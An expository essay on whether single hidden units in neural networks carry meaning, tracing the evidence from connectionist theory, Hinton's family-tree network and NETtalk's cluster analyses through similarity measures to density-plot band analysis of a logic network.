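# Do individual hidden units carry meaning? The evidence from NETtalk to language models

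## The claim that meaning lies in patterns, not in units

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called units or neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Some units take in the input, such as the letters of a word or the pixels of a photograph, and others give the output, such as a pronunciation or the name of an object. The units in between are called hidden units. A network's designers decide what its input and output units stand for, but the behaviour of the hidden units comes from training. Researchers therefore have to study the trained network to find out whether any one hidden unit stands for anything.

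In the 1980s the connectionists, who revived neural networks as models of the mind, popularised the idea that meaning lies in patterns of activity across many units, not in single units. Since then researchers have examined many kinds of network, from models with a few dozen hidden units to language models with millions, and have reported single units that seem to respond to something recognisable, such as an edge or a dog's head. These reports may not contradict the connectionists, whose actual claim was weaker than this summary of it suggests.

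### How a network computes

The description in Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, still fits most networks. Each unit carries a number, its activation, and each connection carries a number, its weight. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation times the weight between them, so a positive weight pushes the second unit up and a negative weight pushes it down. The receiving unit adds up these influences and puts the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function *f*:

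activation of unit j = *f*(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the activations of the units that feed into j, the w's are the weights on those connections, and b is a constant that shifts the point where the unit turns on. Older networks mostly used an S-shaped *f* that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Many later ones use the rectified linear function (ReLU), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The bend in the curve matters because, if *f* were a straight line, any stack of layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums.

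Training starts from random weights. The program presents an example, compares the output with the right answer and measures the error. Backpropagation then works from the output back towards the input, using the chain rule to calculate how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then goes on to the next example. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explain that hidden units are useful because a network without them has no internal representation and must rely on whatever coding its inputs arrive in. Smolensky stresses that the examples specify only the output, not the value a hidden unit should take.

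The term "neuron" needs a little more care in later designs. A convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each such set produces a grid of activations called a channel, and papers usually count the channel as one neuron. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which each layer updates. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's list separately. The MLP is a small network with one hidden layer, which often has four times as many units as the list has numbers. The "neurons" of a language model are nearly always the units of that hidden layer.

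### Four items over four units, and over two

Suppose a network has to tell apart a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, using units that are either on (1) or off (0). Here are three codes that would do it.

| Item | Four units | Two units, by colour and shape | Two units, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1000 | 11 | 11 |
| red square | 0100 | 10 | 10 |
| blue circle | 0010 | 01 | 00 |
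| blue square | 0001 | 00 | 01 |

The four-unit code gives each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. They define a distributed representation as one in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. Both two-unit codes are small examples. In such a code, they explain, each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together pick out the item that belongs to all of their sets. In the colour-and-shape code, the first unit stands for the red things and the second for the circles, so the two units together pick out the red circle.

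Using fewer units can make combinations of items ambiguous. If a red square and a blue circle appear together, the colour-and-shape code switches on both units, which is also its pattern for a red circle. This is the binding problem, which Hinton and colleagues illustrate with two dots on a plane whose coordinates get mixed up. The local code avoids this problem, and it also lets a later unit pick out any group of the four items with one weighted sum. In the scrambled code, no single weighted sum can pick out the circles, because their patterns, 11 and 00, are at opposite corners of the square formed by the four possible patterns.

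Both two-unit codes count as distributed, but the units are easier to interpret in the colour-and-shape code. Its second unit means "circle", while the second unit of the scrambled code is on for red circles and blue squares, a grouping that no ordinary word describes. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, Olah (2023) relates the old term to newer work on neural networks and separates two ideas within it. In composition, independent features combine to describe an item. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units by letting them share units. Olah argues that the two compete for the same capacity. A set of m on-off units has 2^m states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n states, so m units can hold only m of them. If only one item occurs at a time, m units can hold 2^m items, but a weighted sum will often fail to recover them. A layer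 can mix composition and superposition when features are rare enough that most combinations never occur.

So a code can be distributed and still have units whose meaning is easy to state. Much of the later dispute comes from confusing whether a code is distributed with whether its individual units have a clear meaning.

### What the connectionists wrote

Hinton and colleagues did not hold that units are meaningless. In their account each active unit represents a "microfeature" of an item, and their interest was in how units that are individually vague can be jointly precise. Their main example is a network that goes from the spelling of a word to its meaning. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a whole set of words, and it supports every component of meaning that occurs in any of them. A component turns on only if every active middle unit supports it. The chance that a wrong component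 slips through is

[1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

where p is the share of words that have the component, w is the number of words in each unit's set and u is the number of middle units that a word activates. With p at one in a hundred, w at 200 and u at 100, the formula gives about one in two million. Each unit serves 200 words, and the meaning still comes out right.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small version of the network, with 20 middle units and 20 words, which reached 99.9% correct. Removing a middle unit usually caused slightly more errors on several words rather than the loss of one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues write that one cannot point to the place where the memory of a particular item is stored. This remark concerns whole items and doesn't imply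 that individual units have no describable role. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto state, "Each neuron must represent something", and use "distributed" to describe a many-to-many relation between neurons and concepts.

By 1991 the word "distributed" had so many uses that the philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to sort them. According to the account of his survey in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, some authors meant only that a representation is extended, with several units per item. Others meant coarse coding, in which many broadly tuned units overlap and their joint response determines a value. Van Gelder thought that neither sense captured what is essential to distribution and proposed superposed storage, in which the same resources represent more than one item. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), had already called this the essence of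 distribution. Van Gelder's sense of superposition is wider than Olah's. The colour-and-shape code has no more features than units, but it is superposed in van Gelder's sense because the "red" unit helps to represent two items. Van Gelder also allowed that superposition comes in degrees. LibreTexts adds the objection that old-fashioned models which define concepts as lists of shared features are superposed as well. The objection seems right, and it implies that even on van Gelder's stricter definition of distribution, a distributed code may consist entirely of units that one can label.

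Smolensky gives the fullest account of what units mean. He rejects the obvious proposal that each unit has the meaning of a word, which he calls the conceptual unit hypothesis, because such units would have too little computing power. Conventional programs perform complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings, but a unit only adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A network of word-units linked by strength of association might predict how fast people name a word, but it could not answer a question or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Smolensky concludes that units with such simple operations need more complicated meanings. He proposes that the concepts of a task are "complex patterns of activity over many units", and that each unit takes part in many such patterns.

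On this view, individual units still carry meaning, but they represent finer features than the concepts people consciously use to describe the task. Smolensky's example is a model of English past tenses in which the word "go" is a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The model's designers chose those features by hand for its inputs and outputs, and Smolensky left the question of what trained hidden units would represent to future analysis. He also borrows a thought experiment from Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, which tries to isolate the pattern for coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. This leaves a group of active features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee leaves a different group. Coffee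 is therefore represented by a family of similar patterns, not by a single pattern or a single unit.

A unit that detects edges in an image network is therefore consistent with Smolensky's view. People don't consciously note edges when they recognise a dog, so an edge is the kind of feature he expected a unit to carry. He presented this view as a hypothesis and said he would not argue its scientific merits. It concerned the part of human thinking that runs without conscious rules, such as perception and fluent speech, so applying it to a photograph classifier is a natural extension of what he claimed.

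### Three versions of the claim

It helps to separate three claims that often travel under the same slogan, because different evidence would count against each.

The strong claim is that no single hidden unit has a meaning that can be stated. Hinton and colleagues and Smolensky could make their arguments without it. One well-documented unit, such as an edge detector, would refute it. A defender could weaken the claim to "hardly any unit", but testing that would require a survey of whole layers, not just the best examples.

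Smolensky makes the conceptual-level claim that single units carry at most fine-grained features, and that the concepts of the task exist only as patterns across units. A unit in an animal-naming network that responded to dogs of all kinds, and to almost nothing else, would count against this claim but would not be quite enough on its own. If the network still named dogs correctly without the unit, the concept would presumably also exist in a pattern elsewhere. Some cases will be borderline, because the line between feature and concept depends on how people describe the task. A unit for floppy ears represents a feature below the concept "dog", but judges at dog shows discuss ears consciously, so in their task floppy ears might count as a concept.

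The invariance claim is that patterns over groups of units, but not single units, will recur when a network is retrained from different random weights. Smolensky's hypothesis about units leaves this open, but the reasoning is similar. Training corrects only the output, and many ways of dividing the work among the hidden units may produce the same output. Evidence against the invariance claim would be units in one network that each have a close counterpart in the retrained networks. Even without such counterparts, each network could have many readable units, though different ones each time.

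### Four questions for any labelled unit

People usually label a unit "dog" because they have seen it respond to some pictures of dogs. That label counts as evidence for or against any of the three claims only if the unit responds to dogs and to little else, the network uses that response, and the unit is a better place to look than some other combination of units.

A few striking examples are not enough to show that a unit represents dogs. If it responds strongly to spaniels photographed from the front, and to no other dogs, a narrower label would be more accurate.

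A unit's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one class of input than to all others. The choice of test inputs can make this measure badly misleading. If we test the second unit of the scrambled code only on red things, it is on for the circle and off for the square, so it looks like a perfect circle detector. But it is also on for the blue square, which a test using only red things would miss.

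A unit can track something faithfully without the network using it, because its outgoing weights may be too small to affect the output. Researchers usually test for use by ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation at zero or at its average and seeing what the network then gets wrong. Smolensky pointed to early ablation work on NETtalk, a network that turned English text into speech. In an experiment described by LibreTexts, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out how local each unit's function was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing units with more local functions caused more severe and more specific damage. A small effect is harder to interpret, since Hinton and colleagues found slight damage spread over many items in a network where every middle unit took part.

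A network can represent a feature exactly even when no single unit stands for it. Suppose colour is scored +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape is scored +1 for circle and −1 for square. One unit carries colour plus shape, and another carries colour minus shape. The first unit gives 2 for a red circle, −2 for a blue square and 0 for the other two items, so it is puzzling to inspect on its own. Yet the sum of the two units is exactly twice the colour score. The code represents colour as a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is not zero. Olah treats such rotated codes as trivial because the geometry has not changed, but they are a serious problem for anyone who labels units one by one. Smolensky had raised a related difficulty in 1986 with an argument about changing the coordinates that describe a network's state.

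Still, there is reason to expect units to be special, because the activation function acts on each unit separately and so treats units differently from other directions. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. How far this makes units the right place to look for meaning has to be measured, and finding a direction that predicts a label well does not settle the question either. In the four-unit local code, the sum of the red-circle unit and the red-square unit predicts "red" perfectly, but Olah remarks that it would be odd to say this code has a feature for red.

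## Family trees and NETtalk: weight diagrams and cluster analysis

### Reading the weights of a small network

Reading the weights that feed a hidden unit is the most direct way to find out what it responds to. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, did this for a small network that learned who is related to whom in two families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve members, and the two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees include twelve kinds of relationship, such as father, aunt and nephew, and contain 104 facts, each with a person, a relationship and an answer. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and has to turn on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

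The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship. The person units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed six others. Both groups feed a layer of twelve, which feeds a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. Hinton chose this local coding, in which any two people are equally different at the input, to make the problem hard. Nothing in the input encodes that Colin is English or young, so if a hidden unit separates the English from the Italians, the separation must come from training on the facts.

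The same coding makes the weights easy to read. Only one person unit is on at a time, so the sum that reaches a hidden unit is the weight from that person plus the unit's constant. The unit's 24 incoming weights therefore show how it responds to each person. Hinton drew them as a diagram, with white rectangles for positive weights, black ones for negative weights, and each Italian directly below their English counterpart. To make the diagram easier to interpret, he used weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error.

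Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes. Afterwards, the first of the six person units mainly separated English people from Italians, and most of the others did not distinguish the two. The second unit coded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. The sixth coded the branch of the family. None of the six coded the person's sex, probably because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always a woman. One of the six relationship units predicted only the sex of the answer.

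Such features are useful because later units can combine them into rules that cover many facts at once. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer is old too, and this holds in both families. Hinton trained two networks from different random weights and tested each on the four facts he had left out. One got all four right and the other got three.

The strong claim about single units is false for this network. Hinton labelled three of the six person units, and the diagram lets us check each label against every possible input, which is rarely possible in larger networks. But no single unit represents Colin. The network represents him as a pattern of nationality, generation, branch and whatever the other units contribute, much as the connectionists expected. The evidence on the conceptual-level claim is less clear. Families do talk about generations,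 so "generation" could count as a concept of the task rather than a fine-grained feature.

Hinton also described the hidden units of only one of his two networks, so his results don't show whether a nationality unit would appear again. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so splitting a weight w equally between two units reduces the penalty from w² to (w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2. Hinton noticed that weight decay sometimes produced pairs of units with very similar weights for this reason. Even if a unit has a good label, it may therefore not be the only one that represents the feature.

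### NETtalk's hidden units, one at a time

Reading weights becomes much harder when several inputs are on at once. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that turns English spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech. It reads text through a window of seven letters and gives the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 in total. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Of these, 21 stand for features of articulation, such as voicing or the height of the tongue in a vowel, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. The program picks the phoneme whose code makes the smallest angle with the output. There are 29⁷ possible windows, or about 17 billion, which is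 too many to list a hidden unit's response to each.

The network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95% of the phonemes right on the 1,000 most common words of a pocket dictionary. A network with no hidden units reached 82% on the same words, which means that much of English pronunciation doesn't require them. Hidden units add sensitivity to combinations of letters. A version with 120 hidden units did more than memorise its training words. After training on the same 1,000 words, it got 77% of the phonemes right across the full dictionary of 20,012.

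To inspect the hidden layer, Sejnowski and Rosenberg displayed all 80 activations for each letter of each word as white squares whose area showed the level of activity. On average, about 20% of the units (roughly 16) were highly active for a given input, and most of the rest had little or no activation. They concluded that the code was neither local, with only a few active units, nor "holographic", with every unit taking part to some extent. Many units were highly active only for certain letters, certain sounds or certain pairings of the two. A few could be labeled unequivocally, including one that responded only to vowels, but most units took part in more than one regularity.

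The vowel unit is a second counterexample to the strong claim, but it is less well documented than Hinton's. Sejnowski and Rosenberg give no activation figures for it, and a unit that responds only to vowels need not respond to all of them. They also don't say whether the regularities that a typical unit took part in had anything in common. If they did, the unit could still have one simple label. For example, a unit that is active for "k" and for hard "c" has such a label, though it takes part in two regularities, but a unit that is active for "k" and for silent "e" does not.

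### From activations to a tree

Since most units had no simple label, Sejnowski and Rosenberg turned from single units to the whole layer. They suspected that it was organised by letter-to-sound pairs, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat" or "c" pronounced as in "city", and tested this with hierarchical clustering in four steps.

1. For each of the 79 letter-to-sound pairs in the training words, average each hidden unit's activation over all the places where the pair occurs. This gives 79 lists of 80 numbers.
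2. Treat each list as a point in a space with 80 dimensions, one per unit, and calculate the Euclidean distance between every two points. For points x and y this is √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₈₀ − y₈₀)²]. There are 3,081 such distances.
3. Merge the two nearest points into a group, then keep merging the two nearest groups. Under the rule called complete linkage, the distance between two groups is the distance between their two farthest members.
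4. When only one group remains, draw the merges as a tree. Pairs that merged early share a low branch, and the last merge is the split at the top.

Suppose a network has only two hidden units, and their average activations are (1, 0) for letter-to-sound pair A, (0.9, 0) for pair B and (0, 1) for pair C. The distance from A to B is 0.1, from A to C is 1.41 and from B to C is 1.35. A and B merge first, at 0.1. C joins them at 1.41, the larger of its distances to A and B.

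In NETtalk, the top split separated the vowels completely from the consonants. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants followed a mixed scheme that depended more on similarity of sound. The branches are evidence of structure because they match phonetic categories that the clustering procedure never receives. A tree alone would not be evidence, since clustering produces one from any set of points, even random ones. The vowel-consonant distinction also appeared early in learning, when a NETtalk trained on a child's conversation produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling.

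Averaging in the first step, however, discards how a unit's activation varies between words. A unit that averages 0.5 for some pair could be half on every time the pair occurs, or fully on in half of the words and off in the rest. The tree is the same in both cases, but in the second the unit also responds to something in the words besides the pair.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, yet clustering gave the same hierarchies for all three, with some differences in the details. They could not identify units in different networks that had the same function, so they concluded that researchers should look for a network's constant properties in functional groups of cells rather than in single cells. They suggested that the same might hold for the cerebral cortex. The evidence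 for this invariance claim is stronger for the hierarchies than for the units. All three trees were built by the same procedure, although Sejnowski and Rosenberg report no measure of how similar the trees were. They report no procedure for matching units, but later researchers matched units across networks numerically.

### Rosenberg's second network

The split between vowels and consonants may come partly from the designers' choice of output code. NETtalk's code describes sounds by how speakers articulate them, so similar sounds have similar targets, and training could push the hidden layer to copy that arrangement. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this possibility by giving a new version a local output code of 55 units, one for each phoneme. This version also had 80 hidden units. He trained it on 16,000 words, and it got 90% of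 the phonemes right in 1,000 new ones.

Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes, excluding cases the network got wrong. He measured the similarity of two phonemes by the correlation between their lists of 80 averages. The top of the tree again separated vowels from consonants, with two exceptions, so this split does not depend on an output code that describes articulation.

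The lower branches did change. The vowels now divided first by how far forward in the mouth the speaker holds the tongue, then by its height. The consonants grouped around the letters that usually spell them. One group held the consonants at the start of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", which Rosenberg links to the letter "t". In the first NETtalk, the letter had mattered more for vowels and the sound more for consonants. The two studies differ in their output code, their averaging and their measure of similarity, so we cannot attribute the change to any one of these. But it does mean that the finer branches of such a tree depend on the researcher's choices.

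Rosenberg applied factor analysis, which tries to account for many variables with a few underlying ones, to ten simple vowels. Each factor here is a weighted combination of the vowels' activation patterns, so it is also a pattern over the 80 units. A vowel's "loading" on a factor is its correlation with that pattern. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance, and Rosenberg interpreted them as lowness, backness and frontness of the tongue. The neutral vowel at the start of "about" did not fit well, because it had a high loading on frontness even though it is a central vowel.

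He then tried to predict the textbook values of tongue position and tongue height from the three loadings. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.96 in both cases, which means that the loadings explained 92% of the variance. With only ten vowels, three sets of random numbers would explain a third of the variance on average, but both results were statistically significant.

Rosenberg found that spelling explains much of why the network arranged vowels by tongue position, even though it had no information about tongues. He counted how often each letter spells each of the ten vowels in the dictionary and found that vowels with similar articulation have similar spellings. The vowels of "boot" and "book", both high and at the back of the mouth, each correspond to "o" and "u" about equally often. When he repeated the factor analysis on these spelling counts alone, without the network,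 he could predict tongue position almost as well as before, with a correlation of 0.95. For height the correlation was 0.79 and not significant, which suggested to him that a reader needs several letters at once to work out the height of a vowel.

The arrangement of the hidden layer therefore partly reflects English spelling. This helps explain why networks with different weights give nearly the same tree, since they all have to deal with the same regularities. Rosenberg also looked for this arrangement in the network's mistakes and found that it tended to replace vowels with other vowels, especially ones with similar articulation. That fits the idea that the distances affect the network's behaviour, but errors were few, and the corresponding predictions of position and height narrowly missed significance.

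### Rotating the activations

A tree of this kind contains no information about single units, because the Euclidean distance combines the differences across all of them. In the earlier example, let A and B be vowels and C a consonant. Rotating all three points by 45 degrees around the origin changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, so the tree stays the same.

| Item | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
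|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (vowel) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B (vowel) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C (consonant) | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The distances are still 0.1, 1.41 and 1.35, so the clustering gives exactly the same tree. But the units have changed. Before the rotation, unit 1 is on only for vowels and unit 2 only for the consonant. Afterwards unit 2 has nearly the same activation for all three items and is useless for telling them apart. (A NETtalk unit cannot output −0.71, but one can shift and shrink all the points together until every value lies between 0 and 1, and this changes only the scale of the tree.)

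With two units, at least one of them still separates the vowels from the consonant after the rotation. With 80 units, the difference on each unit can become very small. Suppose that one unit is higher by 1 for vowels than for consonants, and the other 79 do not differ. A suitable rotation spreads this difference over all 80 units, so that each differs by only 1/√80, or about 0.11, while the distance between vowels and consonants stays at 1. A difference of 0.11 could easily be hidden by the differences between one vowel and another. A researcher who saw only the tree could not tell the network with a perfect vowel unit from the network with none. Rosenberg's correlations change under some rotations, but they have a similar weakness because they also pool all 80 units into one number.

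This limits what the three matching trees can show about the invariance claim. The trees would have been identical if the three networks had contained the same 80 units in a different order, or if each network had been a rotated copy of the others with no unit in common. The matching trees are good evidence that something recurs at the level of patterns, but they don't show whether individual units recur too.

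Neuroscientists later used similar distance measures to compare brains with computer models, partly because it is hard to tell which unit of a model corresponds to which cell or point in a brain scan (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, *Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2008). Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) write in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that a table of such distances "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons". That helps in comparing a brain with a model, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what one neuron does. Similar distances can also mislead researchers about how a system works. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparisons between primate vision and deep networks have given contradictory results, possibly because researchers wrongly inferred similar mechanisms from similar distances.

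### Meaning as position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of meaning on distances between patterns. In this theory, which his critics named state-space semantics, the activations of a network's units define a space, and two patterns have similar meanings if they lie close together in it. NETtalk's tree shows which patterns are close. The theory needs no labels for single units, since a pattern gets its meaning from its position relative to other patterns. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) write in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the theory would explain why different people largely agree about which things are similar, why people recognise a word faster just after a related one, and why they find some members of a category more typical than others.

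In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised an objection that Laakso and Cottrell describe and then answer. If meaning is position relative to everything else, then what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb" and every other word. No two people share all their concepts, so it is unclear how they could ever mean the same thing. Churchland could reply that their concepts only have to occupy similar positions in the same space, but then he must say when two people's spaces are the same. Fodor and Lepore thought this requires the dimensions of the two spaces to have the same meaning, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. Networks clearly have this problem, since one may have 80 hidden units and another 120, and unit 5 in the first has nothing to do with unit 5 in the second.

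Laakso and Cottrell accept that meaning depends on relations between patterns, but deny that one has to match the dimensions. In their view it is enough that the points have the same distances from one another. Comparing two cluster trees by eye gives only an impression of this, so they proposed a number, in a conference paper that they developed further in 2000. Present the same m inputs to both networks and calculate the distance between every two hidden patterns within each network. This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, which one then correlates:

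similarity = Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)(eᵢⱼ − ē) / √[Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)² · Σ(eᵢⱼ − ē)²]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between inputs i and j in the first network, eᵢⱼ is the distance between the same inputs in the second, d̄ and ē are the averages, and the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The two networks can have different numbers of units. Rotating, shifting or mirroring the points, or enlarging them all by the same factor, doesn't change the similarity. The two codes in the table above have a similarity of exactly 1.

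Laakso and Cottrell tried the measure on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the same light measurements in several codes, which stood in for different kinds of eyes. One code used twelve numbers between 0 and 1, and another wrote those numbers in binary. A third, the "sequential" code, gave only each sample's position in the list. Every network had three hidden units. Networks with the same input code but different starting weights had similarities above 0.87. Similarities between networks with different codes were above 0.8, except in comparisons with the sequential code, which were somewhat lower.

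In a second experiment they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn. Among the others, those with the same input code had an average similarity of 0.934 despite their different sizes. The hidden layers' average similarity to the input patterns was only 0.23 for the light measurements and 0.33 for the sequential code, so they had not simply copied the input.

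The results across input codes are weaker than they look. The binary code already had a similarity of about 0.6 to the twelve-number code before any training. The sequential code was the real test because it had almost no similarity to the others. In the second experiment, networks with that code had a similarity of only about 0.3 to networks with the light measurements, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. The task itself also raises the score. If two networks each sent every sample of a colour to a single point, with the five points equally far apart, they would score a perfect 1 even though they shared only the five categories the experimenters had taught them.

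Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also argue against Churchland that even a good measure of similar meaning could not replace sameness of meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Similarity also fails to carry over from words to sentences. "Cat" resembles part of a sentence about a leopard, since both are felines, and the leopard resembles part of a sentence about an explosion, since both are dangerous, but "cat" resembles nothing in the sentence about the explosion. Similarity does not explain behavior either. Someone who wants a diamond will not settle for a convincing imitation, and an animal needs to react very differently to two similar landscapes if one contains a tiger. Fodor and Lepore argue that things that are merely similar are always similar in some particular respect, and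 that it can matter which.

This is a stronger argument against a theory of what sentences mean than against Laakso and Cottrell's number, which can still show that two networks organise colours in much the same way. But the point about respects also applies to the number and to cluster trees. In Hinton's network, Colin and his Italian counterpart Alfonso have very similar patterns, so the distance between them would be small, and one has to look at the first unit to find that they differ in nationality.

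## Density plots: reading the bands in a unit's activations

A jittered density plot shows how a single hidden unit's activation varies from input to input, which NETtalk's cluster trees do not show. The plot has one dot for each input in the training set. A dot's horizontal position is the unit's activation for that input, and its vertical position is random, which keeps dots with similar activations from covering one another. If many inputs produce nearly the same activation, their dots form a vertical stripe. A gap between two stripes means that no input produced an activation in that range. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000), part of a software manual, explains that a histogram can display the same activations as bars.

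In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues found such stripes, or bands, in a network that judged short logical arguments. They could interpret almost all of the bands. Their method allows one unit to have several labels, one for each band.

### The value unit

The network consisted of value units, a type of unit that Dawson and Schopflocher introduced in 1992. The activation of a value unit is

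activation = exp(−π(net − μ)²)

where net is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs, and μ is the sum at which the unit is most active. The curve has the shape of a bell. It reaches 1 when the sum equals μ and falls towards 0 on both sides, to about 0.46 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.04 at a distance of 1. The S-shaped curve of older networks, by contrast, keeps rising as the sum grows.

Suppose μ is 0 and the unit has three on-off inputs, a, b and c, with weights 1, −1 and 0.4. The last column shows what an S-shaped unit would output for the same sums.

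| a b c | Weighted sum | Value unit | S-shaped unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 0 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 1 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 1 1 | −0.6 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0 1 0 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 1 0 1 | 1.4 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The value unit has five bands. At 1.00, a and b are equal and c is off. At 0.60, a and b are equal and c is on. At 0.04, a and b differ and c is off. The other two bands contain one input each. At 0.32, only b and c are on, and at 0.00, only a and c are on.

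Because the weights of a and b cancel, the inputs in the top two bands are exactly those where a and b are equal. The S-shaped unit can't separate equal from unequal inputs, since its activations for equal inputs lie between those for unequal ones, and no other choice of weights would let it. A value unit can therefore carry a label that an S-shaped unit could not. The gaps between bands mean little in this example, because eight inputs can give at most eight different activations. They are more informative when hundreds of inputs fall into a few bands.

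### The logic network

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen devised the set of 576 arguments that the network learned. Each has two premises and a conclusion, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The first premise contains one of three connectives ("if…then", "or", "not both…and"), and the letters can be negated. Fourteen input units encode the argument and feed ten hidden value units. Three output units give the argument's type and whether it is valid.

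The philosopher István Berkeley describes the analysis in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* (2000). After training, he and his colleagues froze the weights, presented all 576 arguments again and plotted the activations of each hidden unit. They then marked the bands and looked for "definite features", which are properties of the input that every argument in a band shares. There are two kinds:

- A unary feature is an input unit that has the same value throughout the band.
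- A binary feature is a pair of input units that are always equal, or always opposite, throughout the band.

Simple statistics are enough to find both unary and binary features. An input unit with a constant value has a standard deviation of zero. Two units have a correlation of 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always disagree. In the worked example, the band at 1.00 has one unary feature (c is off) and one binary feature (a equals b).

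Hidden unit 8 gave the clearest result, with three bands of 192 arguments each.

| Band of unit 8 | Mean activation | Input units 3 and 4 | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0 1 | or |
| B | 0.11 | 1 1 | if…then |
| C | 0.82 | 1 0 | not both…and |

Berkeley calls this unit a connective detector, and the label holds for every argument in the set. Someone who looked only at the arguments that activate the unit most would have labelled it "not both…and" and missed that it also distinguishes between the other two connectives.

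Unit 8 was not typical, however. Unit 3 has a large band near zero, with 456 arguments and no definite features. Berkeley and his colleagues often found such a band and concluded that it collects the inputs to which the unit's other bands are not sensitive. Band C of unit 3, near 1, contains 86 arguments in which the first letter of the first premise is also the letter of the conclusion, and the second letter is also the letter of the second premise. "B or C; not C; therefore B" has this form. Band B, at about 0.81, contains 12 arguments with both of these features and several more, including the connective "or". (The three counts add up to 554, which leaves 22 arguments unaccounted for.)

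The features of band C are therefore also true of band B. They describe what the arguments in band C have in common, but they don't explain why the 12 arguments in band B fall outside band C. A definite feature is one that every input in the band has, though inputs outside the band may have it too.

Small bands can also have definite features by accident. Suppose each input unit is on half the time, independently of the others. The chance that a given unit stays constant across a band of n arguments is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, and so is the chance that a given pair of units always agrees or always disagrees. With 14 input units, there are 14 possible unary features and 91 pairs. A band of 12 arguments would have about 0.05 accidental features on average, but a band of four would have about 13. The real risk is higher, because arguments of the same type resemble one another in many ways. Accident is not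 a plausible explanation for the features of the 192-argument bands in unit 8.

Berkeley and his colleagues also read rules of inference from combinations of bands. All valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B", which logicians call modus ponens, fell into the same band of each hidden unit: band B of units 2, 7 and 8 and band A of the other seven. Together, the features of these bands amount to a rule with four conditions:

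- The connective is "if…then".
- The second premise has the same letter as the first part of the first premise.
- Those two letters are both plain or both negated.
- The conclusion has the same letter as the second part of the first premise.

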